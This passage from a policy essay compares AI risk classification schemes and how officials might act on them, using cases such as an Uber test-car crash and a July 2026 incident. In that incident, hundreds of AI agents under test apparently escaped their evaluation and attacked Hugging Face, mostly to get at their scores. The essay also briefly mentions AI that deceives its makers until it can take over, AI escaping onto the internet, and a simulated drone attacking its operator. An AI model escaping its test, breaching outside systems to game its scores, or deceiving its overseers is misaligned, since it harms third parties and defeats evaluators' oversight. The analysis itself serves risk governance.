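The Hugging Face case fits both older schemes badly. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to reach roughly human level, rebel, escape onto the internet and hide there while it gathers strength. The agents did escape their test, but mostly to get information about their scores. In Yampolskiy's grid, a fault in the agents' training would count as a mistake, because "independently" refers to changes a system makes to itself. Yet he also lists under "independently" groups of AIs that are dangerous together even if each one is safe, and hundreds of agents took part in this attack. He places those groups after deployment, though, and OpenAI was still testing these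 agents.

The stages are also becoming harder to tell apart. *The AI risk repository* points out that developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. A test can therefore come after one release and before the next. The Uber car raises a similar question, because it was a test vehicle already driving on public roads.

### What the three broad categories hide

The 2019 framing covers all five cases, but it does so with very broad categories. "Accident" includes the vision error that commentators first suspected in the Uber crash, the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and an AI that deceives its makers until it can take over. These need different responses, since ordinary tests may miss a deceptive AI.

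Other descriptions of AI risks support this distinction. *The AI risk repository* classed 72 per cent of its entries on AI that lacks capability or robustness as unintentional, but only 14 per cent of those on AI that pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind also treats mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk.

The Uber crash also belongs in two of the 2019 categories. This makes accidents harder to count, because the crash could be counted once, twice or as a separate mixed type. The overlap is much less of a problem for an official trying to prevent another crash, who can now ask about both the brake and the competition.

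Kilian goes further and says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. If so, structure can't separate one group of risks from the rest. He divides structural risk into social forces that make AI dangerous, AI systems that set off wider harm, and feedback loops between the two. A company that releases an untested model because of a race is an example of the first. His example of the second is using AI to design a biological weapon, which would count as misuse under the 2019 framing. He describes the sorting as "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction leads to others. In the nuclear case, AI may make one state feel vulnerable, and its response may then drive both states to build more military AI.

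These results depend on the choice of cases. Hidden signals from space and flipped bits would have favoured Yampolskiy's classification, which has a column for them, and a failure of an AI that rules the galaxy would have favoured Turchin and Denkenberger's. But officials are much more likely to face car crashes, hackers and nuclear rivals.

### From a category to a policy measure

The 2019 framing is most useful to officials for deciding what to do next. Each perspective suggests what to change, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe also say which experts are relevant.

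| Category | What to change | Examples of measures | Whom to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A malicious person's motives, incentives or access | Review of research before publication; restrictions on dangerous technology; punishment | Experts in other fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as biotechnology |
| Accident | An engineer's patience, competence or caution | More interpretable and robust systems | Machine-learning scientists and engineers |
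| Structure | The incentives that many people or states share | Regulation and legal liability; international norms and institutions | Social scientists and historians |

An official dealing with the hacked medical AI would first ask about access, such as who can alter the system's objective. In the Uber case, engineers could restore the emergency brake in one company's cars. A regulator could require every company to keep it on during tests, so that none would gain an advantage by switching it off.

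Structure is the hardest of the three to act on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a collective norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish violations. A treaty on submarine-tracking AI would be hard to monitor because inspectors can't count software as they count missiles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. An official with a budget could overcome that, but couldn't make a rival state cooperate alone.

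This may help explain why governments kept misuse and some version of accident as headings but not structure. Police and security agencies already deal with malicious people, and safety regulators already deal with faulty products. Structural risk, the framing's only new term, often has no obvious department, so it does worst on the fourth check. Officials may have had other reasons for leaving it out, but this one fits the pattern well.

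The article does make structure more practical by suggesting questions to ask, such as whether a technology makes defensive actions look like offensive ones, forces a trade-off between safety and performance, or makes competition seem winner-take-all. The first question would draw attention to the nuclear problem, and the second to the decision about Uber's brake. An official could use these questions without deciding whether structure is a category.

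Yampolskiy offers less help. He calls his paper essentially a categorized list of ways AI could become a problem, and refers readers to an earlier survey for solutions. A legislator could act on his claim that very little can be done about deliberately malevolent AI until creating it is a crime. More discouragingly, he expects little to work once AI is widespread, except perhaps a benevolent superintelligence that prevents malevolent ones.

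Someone could still work out useful measures from his cells. He warns that "a programmer, tester, even janitor" might sabotage a system before release, which suggests checks on staff and secure development. After release, whoever runs the system would need to protect it from hacking. The 2019 framing would label both sabotage and hacking as misuse, without separating the developer's responsibilities from the operator's.

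Turchin and Denkenberger designed their scheme to link risks to action. They match kinds of agency to groups that society should monitor, including programmers and operators for errors and company owners for reckless risks. When an AI's goals conflict with human values, they blame AI safety researchers, or the organisation that built the AI without enough safety research. They also use the AI's level of power to estimate how much time remains to prepare. Their scheme links risks to action at least as well as the 2019 framing does, so a difference in this respect can't by itself explain why so few people adopted theirs, and its 18 labels are a more likely reason.

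Classifying an incident can also end the inquiry too early. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR, which evaluates AI models and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants companies to log such incidents. It also wants the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out how training and deployment conditions led to the behaviour. Calling the attack an accident directs attention to OpenAI's engineers, who can change the training, but doesn't show whether competition affected their precautions. Greenblatt's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't show this either.

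### Were accident and misuse already familiar?

The terms "accident" and "misuse" matched a division that many engineers and officials already used. Safety specialists try to prevent unintended failures, while security specialists defend against people who want to do harm. Nuclear regulators, for instance, separate the safety of a reactor from its protection against theft and sabotage. An official who knew this division could understand both terms almost immediately and would probably know which colleagues to call.

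Both kinds of risk are also easy to picture. Kilian thinks that technical failures and deliberate misuse get most of the public's attention because they are "visceral and unambiguous". He recalls that in May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that attacked its operator for interfering with its mission. The story led to a flood of reports about rogue military AI, and the Air Force said the next day that it was only a thought experiment. One story can't show how much attention different risks get, but it's hard to imagine a gradual change in incentives receiving similar coverage.

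Familiarity explains why accident and misuse are popular categories better than it explains why the 2019 article succeeded, since Yampolskiy's "by mistake" and "on purpose" make nearly the same division and are just as easy to understand. His other columns and his division by timing are less familiar, as is the 2019 category of structure. Officials may have found the familiar part of either scheme easy and had little use for the rest.

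The division between safety and security is also less reliable for AI that acts on its own. The events of July 2026 were a security breach for Hugging Face and a failure of its own systems for OpenAI. Under the 2019 framing, the attack counts as an accident because no person directed it, yet stronger access controls, the usual remedy for misuse, would also have been relevant. A regulator with separate safety and security departments would need to involve both.

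### Sorting a database and briefing an official

The AI Risk Repository's reviewers chose Yampolskiy's grid partly for its simplicity, which counts against the claim that the 2019 framing is easier in general. But they had to give every entry in a large database exactly one code on each question. Separate columns for cause and time suit that task much better than perspectives that can each apply to any case. An official preparing for a meeting doesn't have to classify a database, and can look at one case from several perspectives.

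The reviewers' results also suggest that the main difficulty, judging intent, is common to both schemes. *The AI risk repository* reports that coders answered "other" on intent for 30 per cent of the risks they classified, compared with 20 per cent for who or what caused the risk and 25 per cent for timing. Often the description didn't mention intent, or it covered both intended and unintended harm. Sorting the same entries into accidents and misuse would be difficult for much the same reason, since that also depends on intent.

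To compare the schemes directly, researchers could assign each official one scheme and ask all of them to classify the same incidents and propose preventive measures. The researchers could measure how often officials using the same scheme chose the same category, then ask crash investigators and security specialists whether the proposed measures would have prevented the harm. A scheme might produce high agreement but ineffective measures, for example if officials all classified the Uber crash as an accident without asking why the car's automatic emergency braking was off.
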